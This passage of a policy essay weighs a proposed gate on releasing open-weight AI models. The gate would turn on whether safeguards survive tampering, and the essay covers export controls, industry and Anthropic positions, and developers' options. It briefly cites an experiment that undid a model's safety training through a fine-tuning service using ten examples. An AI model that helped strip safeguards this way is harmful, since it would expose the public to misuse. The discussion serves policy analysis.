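The simplest defence of the gate is that a narrow one would leave most open models alone. Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face in 2025, and hardly any of them could plausibly reach "High". But many of those models are adaptations of a few leading ones, so a gate that stopped ten models could affect thousands of later projects. Users could still adapt the versions already released.

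A reply in Tech Policy Press to the industry campaign agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. The industry letter tends to merge these two questions.

Defenders can also argue that a standard present methods cannot meet would force companies to develop better methods. A durable safeguard now costs money, may make the model less useful and earns its developer almost nothing. Under a gate, the first company with a safeguard that passed could release its model while its rivals had to withhold theirs. Gomes cites the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals as demanding standards that allowed years for the change, though he uses them to support rules for chips.

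A refrigerator manufacturer needed a replacement chemical to stay in business, whereas an AI developer can withhold its weights and sell access instead, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship Qwen model. The pressure to invent better safeguards would therefore fall mostly on organisations with a strong reason to publish weights, including the universities and non-profits that can least afford the research. Pressure also can't overcome a mathematical limit, such as the one Rosati and colleagues proved for methods that only slow fine-tuning. A gate might still force some progress, particularly on filtering, but legislators shouldn't count on it.

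### Amodei's position, and who gains

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

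He asked instead for three things: tighter controls on chips for China, action against the industrial-scale use of American models' outputs to train rivals, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely. He also disputed the letter's optimism about defence. He worries that a capable model could help turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences would take years.

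In the post, Amodei does not settle what should happen to a model that does badly in these tests. If the results only have to be reported, developers could still release the model. If a bad result blocks release, applying the same test to open and closed models could still affect them very differently. If two models are equally dangerous without their safeguards, the closed one might pass because its developer can monitor use and ban accounts, which isn't possible with the open one. Amodei recognises that open models may carry more risk, but wants tests to establish whether they do and whether developers can reduce it. He describes research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising approach.

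Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse the company of disparaging cheaper competitors. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells chips for running downloaded models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

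Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they offer mostly closed models (Axios, 2026, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). But The Decoder also reports a claim that OpenAI still lobbies against open weights. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still arguing for open weights in December, citing lower AI costs among other benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

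This doesn't show that anyone is wrong, but it is a good reason to want published test results. Companies would find those harder to slant in their favor than general claims about openness or danger.

### Whether foreign weights would defeat a national gate

A national gate cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous model. This is a serious problem for the United States because China dominates open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

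The record of export controls partly supports the objection. Tech Policy Press explains that the American licensing rule of January 2025 exempted open-weight models because nobody can practically contain them after publication. The government never enforced that rule. Like Khawam, the R Street Institute argues that export controls need chokepoints, and it adds that these must be physical. Just Security says that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

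Chips do provide a chokepoint. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop adversaries from using advanced American chips remotely through overseas data centres (NPR, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The licence requirement applies above a level equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running that many for a year would provide:

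750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about half the training compute of the largest Chinese models. The rule could therefore slow the training of the next dangerous model, but it would hardly affect tampering, which may need only one chip for a few hours.

A durability gate has an advantage over export controls on published weights because it applies to a known company before publication, while that company still controls the file. But it covers only some companies.

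How much the gate achieves depends on what foreign developers have already published. Suppose the threshold is 60, an American model scores 72 without its safeguards, and the best foreign open model scores 55. The gate keeps the more dangerous model out of circulation until a foreign developer catches up. That may take only a few months, since the UK's AI Security Institute found that open models trail the frontier by about that much in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder. The delay could still help people repairing software. But if a foreign model with weak safeguards already scores 75, the gate protects almost nobody, and the American company loses users. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

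The objection also depends on Beijing allowing these releases to continue. On 16 October 2026, China proposed requiring export licences for the core technology, including weights, of models that used at least 10²⁶ training operations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten on various measures. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences.

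So the draft may not stop many releases. Before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing gives equal emphasis to development and security and had not decided how to balance them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models if it wanted to. A licensing system would at least give officials a place to add a durability test.

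Amodei thinks safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons because it faces that risk too. Without a global agreement, a national gate can delay the release of dangerous weights when the country's own developers are ahead, but it can't prevent their release permanently.

### What a developer could do when nothing passes

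A developer whose model fails still has several options. The table shows which benefits of openness each one keeps.

| Option | Runs on users' own machines? | Can users retrain it? | Can outsiders study the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable or filtered version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | No | Yes, within the developer's limits | No |
| Vetted access to the weights | Approved users only | Approved users only | Approved researchers only |
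| Staged release | At the last stage | Often earlier, through a hosted service | At the last stage |
| Waiting | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

Releasing a less capable version keeps more of the benefits of open weights than the other options. A hospital could still run the model on its own computers and train it on private notes, though a biologist might need the abilities the developer had removed. The developer would have to repeat the stripped-model test on the new version. Ding and Anderson report that Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no method could eliminate the risk completely.

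With hosted fine-tuning, customers send their data to the developer, which trains a copy of the model for them on its own servers. Customers keep much of their ability to customise the model, but a customer such as a hospital has to let its data leave its own systems. Hosted fine-tuning also needs close supervision. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

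Any hosted service can also disappear, as two of Anthropic's models did for every customer in June 2026. People with their own copies of an open model could have kept working.

Vetted access is most useful for researchers and defenders. A developer can let approved organisations use a model through its servers, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview for defensive security work, or give them the weights. Giving them the weights leaves them more independent, but a single leak would make the model public. Students, small companies and people in countries the developer doesn't trust would probably be the last to get approval.

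In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually. Thinking Machines Lab suggests stages such as monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, with each step depending on the evidence from the last. Z.ai similarly carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Staging suits cybersecurity because organisations can fix flaws before attackers get the model. It helps less in biology if defences take years to build.

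Delaying a release means going without all its benefits in the meantime, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model can become less dangerous to release as defences improve. By then the model may be well behind its competitors, which would matter a great deal to a company hoping to win customers but much less to a researcher who wants to study it or a community that needs a model in its own language.

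### A gate that begins with reporting

A regulator could avoid an immediate ban by requiring only published test results at first. It could then make a pass mark binding for each type of harm once a safeguard against that harm had survived independent tests.

China already does something comparable with exports. While its new controls are still a draft, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk interprets this as a way for Beijing to collect better data before it decides what to license.

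The regulator would have to define success in advance. It could reasonably require that two independent teams fail to break the safeguard within the full budget, on a model about as large as those the gate covers. The teams should be free to rescale the weights, and the protected model should still be useful.

This arrangement might discourage some developers from looking hard for a durable safeguard, because a company that found one would bring the binding rule into force for itself as well as its competitors. The regulator should therefore fund independent research and set a date for reviewing the rule even if no safeguard has passed by then. Developers might also rush to publish weights before the rule takes effect. ChinaTalk argues that the Chinese draft creates the same incentive because it exempts weights that are already public.

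The biggest problem with a reporting phase is that models released during it cannot be recalled. If the threshold is set at serious help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, the lack of a working safeguard is a reason to hold the model back, and requiring only a report would be too weak.

A better design would require only reporting for less dangerous models but impose a binding rule on the most dangerous ones from the start. With a danger threshold of 60, for example, developers of models that scored between 45 and 60 would only have to test their safeguards and publish the results. Models that scored above 60 would have to pass the test before release. If independent teams later confirmed that a safeguard worked, the regulator could lower the binding threshold to 45. Until then, the rule might well ban the open release of every model above 60, and legislators should say so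 when they vote on it.
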